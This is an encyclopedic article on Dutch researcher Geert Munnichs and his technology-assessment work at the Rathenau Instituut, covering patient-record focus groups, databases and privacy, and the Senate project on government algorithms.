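# Geert Munnichs: career and research at the Rathenau Instituut

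## What is known of Geert Munnichs' education and career?

Geert Munnichs is a Dutch researcher in technology assessment, the study of how science and technology affect society. Munnichs studied in Wageningen and earned a doctorate in political philosophy at Groningen, then worked from 2002 until at least 2020 at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, a public institute that informs the Dutch parliament and the public about these effects. Munnichs' work there covered food and health, animal welfare, biotechnology, medical records, personal data and, in the later years, cybersecurity. Munnichs wrote most of the reports with colleagues, so it is often hard to tell whose ideas they contain. Biographical information is also scarce, and most of the dates come from a 2012 speaker's biography.

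### Technology assessment and the Rathenau Instituut

Technology assessment starts from the needs of public debate and politics, whereas university research mostly starts from curiosity. In a self-evaluation of its work between 2000 and 2005, the Rathenau Instituut (2006) described the task as strengthening public debate and political judgement on the social and ethical questions raised by modern science and technology. The subject may be new, such as nanotechnology, or so familiar that people no longer notice the technology in it, such as the electricity supply. To enter the work programme then, a subject had to have science or technology central to the problem, matter politically, socially or morally, and require a debate that was missing, stuck or too narrow. An exploratory project then examined what was happening, who had a stake in it, where the controversies and taboos lay, and what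 government bodies were doing. Some subjects went on to a deeper study, in which researchers could add expert meetings, hearings or citizens' panels to the reading and interviews. They took the results, with conclusions and recommendations, to the lower house of parliament and the parties concerned.

The Dutch government founded the institute in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment. Its present name honours Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), an early figure in Dutch science and technology policy, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Who we are*. The institute informs both houses of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament, on request and on its own initiative, according to its *About us* page. Most of its money comes from the state. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science provides the basic funding through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences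 (KNAW), and the institute also does contract research for ministries, provinces and European institutions, according to Kooperation international's *Niederlande*, a German profile of the institute. Because it also comments on state policy, the institute needs some protection from the state. It belongs administratively to the academy rather than a ministry, and its own board decides the work programme, which the institute renews every two years after consulting outside parties, according to EPTA's *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile by the European network of such bodies. In 2006 the institute insisted that independence is different from neutrality, since a good analysis sets out the options and their implications but may also conclude that some of them are dead ends.

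### Wageningen and Groningen

Munnichs studied environmental health, philosophy and history in Wageningen. The main source for this education is a short biography that KIVI, the Dutch society of engineers, published when Munnichs lectured to its philosophy and technology department. It is unclear from the biography when these studies took place or whether they made up one degree or several.

KIVI announced the speaker as "dr.ir. Geert Munnichs". The Dutch title *dr.* marks a doctorate. *Ir.*, short for *ingenieur*, is the traditional title of Dutch university graduates in engineering or agricultural science, and Wageningen graduates have long used it. Its holders need not have worked as engineers. The director and several senior staff of the Rathenau Instituut also carry both titles. The institute's own publications, however, print Munnichs' name without titles, including on the opening slide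 of the 2012 lecture and the title page of a 2017 report. The evidence for the titles is therefore KIVI's notice, which also describes an education consistent with both.

Munnichs received a doctorate in social and political philosophy from the University of Groningen in 2000. KIVI gives the title of the thesis in English as "Public discontent and political credibility. Democratic legitimacy in a de-pillarised society". This is a literal translation of the title and subtitle of *Publiek ongenoegen en politieke geloofwaardigheid* (2000), a doctoral thesis that a library catalogue for Benelux studies lists without an author. The matching title, subtitle, year and type of work leave no reasonable doubt that Munnichs wrote it.

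"De-pillarised" refers to the breakdown of the separate social blocs, or pillars, in which Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists lived for much of the twentieth century. Each pillar had its own party, unions, newspapers and broadcaster, and many people voted as their pillar did. From the 1960s these blocs broke down, and parties could no longer count on inherited loyalty. The subtitle of the thesis points to the question of what makes a democracy legitimate without that loyalty. According to the summary, by the early 1990s the debate about Dutch democracy centred on public discontent with politics, which several observers believed threatened the legitimacy of the parliamentary system. The catalogue reproduces only this statement of the problem, so it does not show whether Munnichs shared the observers' alarm or what the thesis proposed in response.

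Munnichs also worked in Wageningen at Studium Generale, a university office that organises lectures and debates for a general audience, and as a postdoctoral researcher at the university. The order of events is a little uncertain because KIVI's text mentions the doctorate of 2000 and then places these jobs "before that". Read literally, this would mean Munnichs was a postdoctoral researcher before holding a doctorate. The phrase more probably refers to the time before the Rathenau Instituut, which would put the postdoctoral post between 2000 and 2002 and the work at Studium Generale either before or after the doctorate.

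### At the institute, 2002–2020

Munnichs joined the institute's Technology Assessment department as a senior researcher in 2002, according to KIVI. The institute's self-evaluation covers these years but has no list of staff or appointments. Munnichs appears in it only once, among the publications of October 2005, as co-author with W. Koert and L. Sterrenberg of *Gezonde voeding: roep om overheidsbemoeienis groeit* ("Healthy food: the call for government involvement grows"). This was an eight-page "message to parliament", a format the institute used to give members of parliament a quick view of a problem and possible solutions. The institute had been working on healthy eating since 2002 and had held a public debate on overweight in November 2004. The publication is consistent with a start in 2002 but does not confirm it.

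Munnichs' one short publication in three years is little for a senior researcher, probably in large part because of how the Rathenau Instituut then worked. In 1999 an outside committee judged the institute too small to do its own research and urged it to concentrate on debate and publicity. The institute largely followed this advice. It commissioned studies from universities and consultancies or hired guest researchers, while its own staff led projects and organised meetings, so many studies from this period carry outsiders' names. By 2006 the institute had come to see this as a mistake, because staff who did no research of their own could not come across as experts in the press or react quickly when a subject became topical. It now wanted more senior researchers in house, with experience of public debate and policy advice. Munnichs' background would fit that description, although no document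 connects the two.

In 2010 Munnichs became coordinator of the department, a post in the older of the institute's two research branches. The newer branch, Science System Assessment, started in the autumn of 2005 with four people and studies how science works, including its funding and policy. A coordinator's duties in 2010 are not documented. Coordinators now sit on the institute's management team, and if they already did in 2010, Munnichs moved from doing research to managing it.

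*Het epd opvattingen van burgers* (2010), by J. ter Berg, Y. Schothorst and Munnichs, is a 52-page report on citizens' views of the electronic patient record. Ter Berg and Schothorst are also named on studies of public opinion about livestock farming, organ donation and sport that the market research agency Veldkamp carried out for the institute in 2003 and 2004. Munnichs was probably the institute's author on the 2010 study, with others running the group discussions, but the bibliographic record does not show who did what.

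Munnichs gave the lecture for the engineers on 13 June 2012, according to his slides. The slides, *Technology Assessment* (Munnichs, 2012), list parliament as the department's first audience and present the institute as a bridge between science, politics and the public. The lecture's main subject was how to deal with public concerns about technology. KIVI's biography also shows how broad the work had become in ten years. It lists security and privacy, food and health, animal welfare and biotechnology, with large databases, the future of the city and biomedical developments as the most recent topics. These topics cover a good part of what the institute studied in that decade, so the list may reflect Munnichs' responsibilities as a coordinator as much as his own research.

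After 2012 the evidence consists of publications. Munnichs and Kool (2013), a report in Dutch for the institute, is the first known work that Munnichs wrote with Linda Kool, a colleague there. *Een nooit gelopen race* (in English, *A never-ending race*), by Munnichs, Matthijs Kouw and Kool (2017), deals with cyberthreats and ways to strengthen resilience against them. Munnichs is the first author of both reports. First place often goes to the person who led the work, but neither report's citation shows who wrote which part.

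The last firm date for Munnichs at the Rathenau Instituut is June 2020, eighteen years after he joined. *Cyberweerbaar met nieuwe technologie* (2020), by van Boheemen, Munnichs and colleagues, is a study of new technology for cyber resilience. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Enhance cyber resilience with new technology*, the institute carried out the study at the request of the Cyber Security Council, a Dutch advisory body. The study's author note lists Munnichs and four co-authors under the Rathenau Instituut, and the sixth author, Anouk Vos, under the firm Radically Open Security. It gives no job titles, so Munnichs may or may not still have been a coordinator.

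The department may have changed since 2012, when it was called the "Technology Assessment department". That name does not appear in EPTA's description of the institute, which dates from when the 2021 and 2022 programme was the most recent. EPTA described small teams doing most of the work within one department for research and dialogue. Munnichs' 2012 job title is therefore a poor guide to his position in the final years.

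### After 2020

Munnichs appears to have left the Rathenau Instituut. The institute's *Our Staff* page, as it stood on 25 February 2026, lists management, researchers, communication and support staff, but not Munnichs. The departure would have been in the five and a half years between the 2020 report and that date, but the page doesn't give a date or reason. No later position has been found.

Not much should be read into Munnichs' absence from the list. Five people from the institute wrote the 2020 report, and only Kool was still listed in February 2026. Pieter van Boheemen, Gijs Diercks and Jurriën Hamer were no longer on the list, nor was Kouw, the third author of the 2017 report. Kool had meanwhile become a coordinator, the post that Munnichs took up in 2010.

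Kool is also the only co-author who appears more than once in the publications below, in 2013, 2017 and 2020. All three reports date from after Munnichs became coordinator, and two concern cybersecurity. At least on cybersecurity, the views in the reports come from a lasting collaboration rather than from Munnichs alone.

| Year | Publication | Co-authors | Munnichs' place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
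| 2000 | *Publiek ongenoegen en politieke geloofwaardigheid*, doctoral thesis | None | Sole author |
| 2005 | *Gezonde voeding: roep om overheidsbemoeienis groeit*, message to parliament | W. Koert, L. Sterrenberg | Second of three |
| 2010 | *Het epd opvattingen van burgers*, focus-group report by ter Berg and colleagues | J. ter Berg, Y. Schothorst | Third of three |
| 2013 | Report in Dutch by Munnichs and Kool | Linda Kool | First of two |
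| 2017 | *Een nooit gelopen race*, report by Munnichs and colleagues | Matthijs Kouw, Linda Kool | First of three |
| 2020 | *Cyberweerbaar met nieuwe technologie*, report by van Boheemen and colleagues | Pieter van Boheemen, Linda Kool, Gijs Diercks, Jurriën Hamer, Anouk Vos | Second of six |

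## How did Munnichs think citizens' concerns about technology should count?

Munnichs held that politicians should take citizens' concerns about a technology seriously, even when those citizens know little about it. He wanted the concerns to have a place in debate and policy, not a veto. He set out this view most fully in his 2012 lecture to the engineers. The lecture's main example is a study of the electronic patient record, which he had presented to the Dutch Senate in 2009. He also worked on the related questions of which experts the public can trust, in a 2004 article, and how much control people have over their own data, in a volume on databases that he co-edited in 2010.

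### Trust in experts

The earliest of these texts, *Whom to Trust?*, is by Munnichs (2004) alone and appeared in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*. It starts from a paradox. Most people cannot assess the risks of a new technology themselves, so they depend on scientists, whose views reach them through the media. But scientists often contradict one another, and the public has no clear standard for choosing between them.

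Munnichs argued that no neutral expert can settle the matter, because anyone who applies scientific knowledge to a practical question also makes value judgements. Genetically modified crops, the subject of some of the literature he cited, illustrate this. Two biologists may agree on how often pollen from such a crop reaches wild plants and still disagree about whether that is harmful.

Munnichs wanted an unbiased dispute open to both experts and counter-experts. Some of these experts will share the public's worries and can be expected to voice them. Their commitment can make the outcome more trustworthy, because it widens the range of what the experts examine. Munnichs did not conclude that expertise is mere opinion, or that ordinary citizens should help estimate risks.

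This solution works only for worries that some expert shares. It also suits worries about risk better than other kinds. A patient who fears that the doctor will look at the screen instead of listening has a real concern, but a risk assessment is unlikely to address it.

### The argument of the 2012 lecture

The lecture survives as slides in note form, so the links between its steps are partly reconstructed. Munnichs began with the growing influence of science and society on each other. He then turned to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that late modern societies produce a new type of risk. Technology opens up unprecedented possibilities, but because knowledge is uncertain, it also has unforeseen consequences.

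Citizens have responded to such risks since the 1970s. Munnichs listed the environmental and anti-nuclear movements, followed by concerns about food safety, genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, digital privacy and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. Controversies like these affect public support for a technology, and governments and companies have to decide how to deal with them.

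The lecture was part of a series called *Maatschappelijke verblijfsvergunning*, or "social residence permit". Applied to technology, the phrase suggests that a working, legally licensed product still needs society's consent to stay. The slides don't define the phrase, and it may not have been Munnichs' own, since it was the title of the series.

The classic response to public concern is a committee of experts, often an ethics committee. The Netherlands has such committees for animal experiments, biotechnology and medical research. Munnichs considered them an insufficient answer to public concerns because, in his view, they concentrate on regulatory decisions about particular applications and have little room for broader issues. This goes further than the 2004 article, where he relied on experts to bring the public's worries into the debate. The two positions are compatible, though, since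 the article was about estimating risks and the lecture was about everything else that people may want to discuss.

The Rathenau Instituut's alternative was to seek out the public itself. Its staff followed the media, organised debates and did public research, which means studying what citizens think through panels, surveys or focus groups. Munnichs described a focus group as an in-depth interview with about eight people at once, who answer prepared questions, receive information in rounds and discuss the subject with each other. There was no standard format, as his own examples showed:

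| Subject | Participants | Length | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to killing day-old male chicks | 5 groups of 8 | 2 hours | Short explanation on the spot |
| Electronic patient record | 5 groups of 8 | 2 hours | Short explanation on the spot |
| Electronic child record and online customer profiles | 2 groups of 9 | 6 hours | Consultation of experts |
| Climate measures (World Wide Views, in 45 countries) | 10 groups of 10 | 8 hours | Detailed brochure in advance |

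### The patient-record study

The electronic patient record was a planned national network through which doctors and pharmacists could consult each other's patient files. In November 2008 the health ministry sent every household a letter with an objection form. Anyone who did not return the form was included. The lower house passed the bill in February 2009, but the Senate's health committee found some of the government's answers to its questions inadequate. The committee arranged a meeting with experts on 9 December 2009 and asked the Rathenau Instituut to find out what citizens thought.

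Munnichs had a large part in the preparations. The background paper, *Startnotitie Expertmeeting elektronisch patiëntendossier (EPD)* (Munnichs, 2009), appeared under his name and covers data quality, access and security, patients' rights, and the choice between a national and a regional system. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Programma Expertmeeting EPD* (2009), he presented the focus groups before the first of the four expert sessions.

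Munnichs had a smaller part in the focus-group report than the library record suggests. The title page of *Het EPD* credits only ter Berg and Schothorst (2010), of the research agency Veldkamp, and lists Munnichs as the institute's contact person. Veldkamp ran the discussions and wrote the report. The institute commissioned the work, agreed the questions and supplied the information for participants. Munnichs took his own notes of the discussions, which the institute could follow on closed-circuit television.

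Thirty citizens and eight medical support workers, such as nurses and pharmacy assistants, took part. Veldkamp divided the citizens into four groups by education and by how much contact they had with doctors, partly so that the highly educated would not dominate. The invitations did not mention the subject. Participants first wrote down individually what they thought the record was and what it was for, and gave their opinion of it. The researchers then handed out information in stages, about the system's purpose, who would have access, and how security and patients' rights would work, and asked for participants' views before and after each reading. At the end they asked whether participants would now object to the exchange of their data.

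Most participants accepted the purpose. They expected fewer medication errors and saw a clear benefit in emergencies, when a patient may be unable to speak. They worried mostly about who would see the data. They firmly rejected access for insurers and for the UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, and were especially sensitive about psychiatric information. Some doubted that such a large computer system would work at all, and others feared that the file would prejudice doctors. One participant had gone to a second eye doctor after the first did nothing, and thought the second might not have looked with an open mind after reading the first one's notes.

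Participants were pleasantly surprised by the rights planned for patients. Patients would be able to read their own file, see who had consulted it, hide parts of it and refuse access to particular doctors, and doctors would have to ask permission before consulting it. Many participants would trust the system only if patients had this control. But the information changed few decisions. Two people who had not objected before would now do so, and one medical worker dropped her plan to object.

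Munnichs (2009), in *Presentatie focusgroepen EPD door het Rathenau Instituut*, told the senators that people who do not object may still be worried, which the ministry's forms could not have shown. Some participants had thrown the letter away, and others had waited for more information. A few of the medical workers believed that they had objected by not replying. A handful of worried people who stayed silent is enough to show that silence is not always consent, but 38 participants are too few to estimate how many such people there were in the country.

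### Unrepresentative and uninformed?

Three of the eight people in one focus group had objected to the record, and Munnichs told the senators that this showed the study was not representative, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de expertbijeenkomst over het elektronisch patiëntendossier* (2010). Nationally, about 400,000 people had objected, or roughly one in forty. Focus groups can still establish the range of opinions and the reasons behind them. In the lecture, Munnichs called this more interesting than percentages for and against, because people often shared the same arguments and only weighed them differently.

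He did not always keep to this limit. He ended the lecture by demanding that "widely shared" concerns about security and privacy have a place in political debate and policy. But ter Berg and Schothorst expressly said their method does not measure frequency, so it cannot show how widely people share a concern. The best support for the phrase is that similar worries came up in all five groups, despite their differences in education and experience.

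A survey can supply the missing numbers. *Killing day-old chicks?* (Leenstra, Munnichs and colleagues, 2011) combined focus groups with a public survey about the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they lay no eggs and yield too little meat. Munnichs was the second of its six authors. The researchers used a film to explain current practice and the alternatives. In that study, 60% favoured finding an alternative, according to *Dutch Consumers Want End To Killing Layer Males*, a summary by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics. But Munnichs pointed out in the lecture that survey respondents get less information and cannot discuss the subject.

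The harder objection is that citizens may lack knowledge, which Munnichs' colleague Frans Brom raised at the Senate meeting. In *Inleidingen op de thema's* (Brom and Munnichs, 2009), the text of their introductions to the sessions, Brom noted the criticism that many citizens knew little about the patient record and seemed unable to weigh its benefits and risks. He asked what the 400,000 objections then meant.

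Munnichs gave two answers in the lecture. One was that even a poorly informed first reaction is useful, because it indicates how the wider public may respond. This is sound, but it only gives politicians a reason to expect trouble, and they could respond with a better publicity campaign. His other answer was that respondents "don't talk nonsense" and that they often weigh matters carefully and bring up new arguments. If so, politicians should also consider whether the citizens have a point.

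The patient-record study gives this second answer some support. When participants read that 200,000 to 300,000 access cards would be in circulation, several replied that nobody could stop staff from lending them out or thieves from stealing them. Bart Jacobs, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, raised much the same worry in his chapter of *Databases*, edited by Munnichs, Schuijff and Besters (2012). He argued that the system relied too heavily on staff being careful, and that the number of cards made it vulnerable.

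Participants also made plain mistakes. Many believed that the record would contain all their medical data. One did not want the doctor's assistant to know why she was making an appointment, until another participant pointed out that the assistant could already look in the file. More information did not always help. Some highly educated participants found the institute's text so positive that they took it for advertising. Others read that the system would "start with" two types of file and concluded that employers or insurers would get access later.

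Munnichs acknowledged this difficulty too. He told the engineers that results depend on how researchers select and inform participants, the time for discussion and group dynamics, and that it is still hard to know what people take in. So his claim holds better for the reasons people give than for their factual beliefs or final verdict.

The Senate blocked the patient record in the spring of 2011, partly because of concerns about security and privacy. The focus groups shared these concerns, but experts had raised them at the same meeting, so it is impossible to say how much the citizens' views contributed.

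### Databases and digital autonomy

The volume that includes Jacobs' chapter first appeared in Dutch in November 2010. Munnichs was one of its three editors and the first-named author of the opening essay, which draws lessons from six case studies by other researchers and one of the editors. The essay's main claim is that the risks of a database depend on its design, including the technology, who may use the data and how people can correct mistakes. In most of the cases, the designers had served the organisation running the database and paid little attention to the people whose data it held.

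The design of a system that charges people for travelling affects how easily they can be tracked. The Dutch public transport card stores journeys in a central database, together with the personal details of travellers who do not use an anonymous card. Police and prosecutors can consult the database, although it was not built for that purpose. One proposed version of a road charge for cars would have made tracking harder, because only the driver would have been able to see the journeys. The operator would have received encrypted data that was enough to send a bill.

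The essay links design to digital autonomy, which is people's ability to know and influence what is done with their data. It starts from the view that privacy concerns both whether strangers see personal information and how organisations use data to form a picture of someone and act on it. Munnichs and colleagues took an example from a 2009 report by the Dutch National Ombudsman. A former acquaintance had stolen a businessman's identity, and the government's information system listed the businessman as a drug offender for years. The police repeatedly arrested him and searched his house. He knew about the error and could prove each time that he was the wrong man, but he could not get the entries deleted.

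The editors did not see databases as a threat in themselves. Government registers also establish people's right to vote and to receive social security, and a well-designed system can let citizens check and correct their data online. The editors recommended that designers use technical protection where they can, give citizens as much control as possible, and collect only the data needed for a clear goal. They also wanted an independent body to supervise the design and operation of databases. Munnichs and Kool's 2013 report covers a related subject, the autonomous citizen in the information society.

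The emphasis on control matches what the focus groups had asked for, but their discussions also revealed a weakness in it. People with a chronic illness in the family, who had many medical contacts and probably the most data in the system, wanted to decide who could see which part of their file but had less energy to do so. For them, technical protection and independent supervision may matter more than personal control, because neither requires any effort from the patient.

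## What part did Munnichs have in the work on government algorithms?

There is no evidence that Munnichs took part in the Rathenau Instituut's work on government algorithms for the Dutch Senate. The institute supported a Senate working group in 2021 and 2022 with two unsigned notes and a series of expert meetings. The senators thanked three staff members by name, Jurriën Hamer, Linda Kool and Roos de Jong. The only known link to Munnichs is a footnote in the first note that cites a report he co-wrote. The Senate later set up a permanent committee on digitalisation, which was one of the options the institute had listed. The government was still dealing with other requests in December 2025.

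### Who did the work

The Rathenau Instituut published both notes under its name alone. *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* ("Grip on algorithmic decision-making by government") dates from March 2021. *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming* ("Algorithmic government decision-making") closed the project in September 2022.

Anyone at the institute could have contributed to an unsigned note, so the records of the meetings are better evidence. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021) records that the chair of a closed session in May 2021 welcomed Hamer, De Jong and Kool as the institute's staff. Its *Verslag van drie deskundigenbijeenkomsten* (2021) records that the chair of the last meeting that October thanked the same three. Hamer and Kool also wrote the institute's report on weighing up algorithms, *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022), with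 Amber Lemmens.

Munnichs may have left the institute by then. His last known report there, *Digital threats to democracy*, came out in October 2020, a few months after the study of cyber resilience, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2020* (2021). The *Annual Report 2021* (2022) does not list him as an author of any report.

The report in the footnote is *More grip on digitisation* (2020), a 232-page comparison of how parliaments in different countries deal with digital technology. Munnichs was the last of its four authors. The Senate note cites it only on whether the two Dutch houses could work together on digital matters, as the British houses do in joint committees. De Jong was the first author and also worked on the Senate project, so the report's findings could have reached the senators without Munnichs's help.

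### What worried the institute

Algorithmic decision-making covers government decisions that a computer makes or helps to make. The Rathenau Instituut distinguished rule-based systems from learning systems. Rule-based systems follow "if, then" instructions written by people, and the Dutch government has long used them to award benefits, grant permits and collect traffic fines. Learning systems find patterns in large amounts of data. By 2021 the government had used them for about five years, for example in SyRI, which estimated the chance that someone had committed fraud.

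Either kind of algorithm can advise an official or decide alone, but the learning systems mostly advised. Mariette Lokin, a legal researcher who also worked at the finance ministry, told the senators that the tax authority made no fully automated decisions based purely on machine learning. Her paper is among the meeting documents of the Eerste Kamer (2021).

The institute's first worry was that nobody may be able to check how a system reaches its results. In a rule-based system, people chose every rule, but they may not have had the authority to do so. Dutch law on debt collection, for instance, protects part of a debtor's income and gives exact amounts and calculations for single people, single parents and couples, which a programmer can copy almost directly. Withdrawing a permit is different, because someone has to judge which defects are serious enough. An official can do that case by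 case, but a programmer has to decide in advance for everyone, and so makes policy that parliament never sees. In a learning system, the software may determine which criteria matter, and reading the code gives only limited insight into how it uses them.

The institute also feared that automated systems leave officials too little room to treat an unusual case differently, and that they can violate rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Removing ethnicity from the data does not rule out discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for it. A court banned SyRI because it found the intrusion on citizens' rights disproportionate to the benefit to society.

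Even a simple database can do harm, such as the file of number plates that the Dutch police use to decide which cars to stop. If the file contains an error, they may stop the same innocent driver repeatedly. The error may have come from the driving-test agency, the vehicle authority or a municipality, so the driver may not know where to complain. An official can often mark an entry as incorrect, but linked systems may still cause problems. The National Ombudsman held the police responsible for the file's reliability and for getting errors corrected, even when another body had supplied the wrong information.

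This case resembles that of the businessman with the false criminal record in the 2010 essay on databases that Munnichs co-wrote. But both cases come from the National Ombudsman, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Munnichs influenced the note.

### Where the Senate can act

The Senate reviews bills, but many algorithms are never part of one. SyRI came before the Senate because a law on work and income agencies allowed for it. The police use the Crime Anticipation System to predict where crime is likely and decide where to send officers. That system did not come before the Senate, because the existing law on police data covered it.

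Even when there is a bill, the system usually does not exist yet. Senators then have to decide whether its benefits justify the intrusion without knowing whether it will work. The Rathenau Instituut organised the project around four points, and its closing note lists options for each:

| Point | Difficulty for the Senate | Options in the closing note |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Agencies can introduce systems under existing laws | Compulsory impact assessments, reported to parliament; a right to information; legal standards for explanations; a ban on some decisions without human involvement |
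| Proportionality | Senators lack information, and one system may concern several committees | A regularly updated checklist; closer cooperation with ministries and agencies; more support for parliament; a permanent digital committee |
| Human involvement and supervision | Officials may have no room to depart from the computer's result, and regulators may notice faults too late | A yearly "data budget" that lists the government's data flows |
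| Checks after adoption | A system's effects become clear only in use | Compulsory evaluations, including temporary laws that lapse without a successful one |

An impact assessment examines how a system may affect people's rights before an agency starts using it. European privacy law already required one in some cases, but those assessments mainly covered privacy. The institute wanted the Senate to consider a broader duty that would also cover rule-based systems. It cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tens of thousands of parents got into serious financial trouble, as proof that rule-based systems can also endanger human rights.

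### The expert meetings

The Senate's justice committee set up the working group in September 2020, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023). After the closed session in May 2021, all senators could attend meetings on 5, 12 and 26 October. The first covered the technology, the second the legal basis and proportionality, and the third human involvement and later checks.

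The institute had a good deal of influence over what the senators heard. It drew up a long list of experts, made the final choice together with the working group, and commented on the experts' short papers and slides. The experts could still decide what to present. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the senators that she and the institute had discussed whether to keep one of her slides, and that she had kept it because she thought it important.

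The experts disagreed most clearly about whether governments should use learning systems that nobody fully understands in their decisions at all. According to the Eerste Kamer, the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier thought such systems unsuitable for making decisions directly. He argued that when a government carries out a law with algorithms, the algorithms become the rules that citizens face. Learning algorithms keep changing, so it is hard to check that they still match the law. He thought they could perhaps support officials, with training and safeguards.

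Robert van Doesburg, of the research organisation TNO, agreed that citizens cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. He suggested a possible solution in which experts would first write out the legal reasoning that could lead to each outcome, and a statistical system would then indicate which line of reasoning probably fits the case. Someone refused a residence permit might learn that the likely reason was the lack of a valid passport, and could respond by producing one. Van Doesburg admitted that nobody had tried this.

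An agency can partly address Passchier's worry about constant change by training a system once and then freezing it. His worry about legitimacy is harder to address, because a frozen system can be just as difficult to compare with the law. Van Doesburg's proposal would help only if the reasoning it produced were good enough to justify the decision by itself. Otherwise the citizen would be arguing against a plausible explanation instead of the real one.

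In its first note, the institute called it crucial that citizens can explain their situation to a person who can overrule the computer. Arjan Widlak of the Kafkabrigade, a foundation that documents how citizens get stuck in bureaucracy, questioned this remedy. He thought it a misconception that only people can make government humane, or that individual treatment is the answer. Individual treatment deals with the consequences of a problem, and an official who works with an AI system will also decide differently because the information has changed. The number-plate file supports his point. A sensible police officer can let the driver go, but the next one will stop the same car until someone corrects the file.

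### What came of it

The government replied in February 2023. In *Reflectie op Notities van de Eerste Kamer over artificiële intelligentie* (2023), the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) welcomed the Senate's interest and said it appreciated the institute's support. The Senate debated the subject on 21 March, and several senators proposed motions.

Jeroen Recourt, who had started the working group with Gala Veldhoen, asked the government in *Motie van het lid Recourt c.s* (2023) to set out which values and behaviour in a democracy must always depend on human action and contact, and to test its policies and laws against the answer. The Senate adopted the motion a week later with only two parties against, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023). The motion is broader than the ban in the closing note, which concerned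 only certain decisions, but it leaves the government to decide what must depend on human action and contact.

A motion by senator Prins addressed the problem of the Crime Anticipation System. According to the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), the motion stated that the government could introduce automated decision-making under existing laws without involving parliament.

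The clearest result came on 16 January 2024, when the Senate voted to set up a permanent committee on digitalisation, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemming brief Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2024). The institute had raised this possibility in both notes, but the lower house had had such a committee since the spring of 2021, and five senators from different parties made the proposal that passed.

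Progress on lawmaking was slower. In *Motie van het lid Veldhoen c.s*, Veldhoen (2023) argued that parliament needed to be better equipped to check digital legislation, and asked the government to look into a new way of preparing laws that algorithms will help to carry out. By March 2024 the government had a working method and promised to try to get ministries to use it. In June the GroenLinks-PvdA senators asked for a commitment to results instead of effort, in a letter that Veldhoen signed as chair of the new committee. They still cited the institute's note of March 2021.

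In July 2025 the government sent the Senate its analysis of a public consultation on algorithmic decision-making, with the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). A further letter from the ministry, dated 18 December 2025, covers Veldhoen's motion and a promise that human-rights assessments of AI use will be carried out, repeated and published. The promised assessments are close to the impact assessments in the closing note, although the lower house had also called for compulsory assessments before that note appeared. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the data budget or the ban on certain automated decisions.
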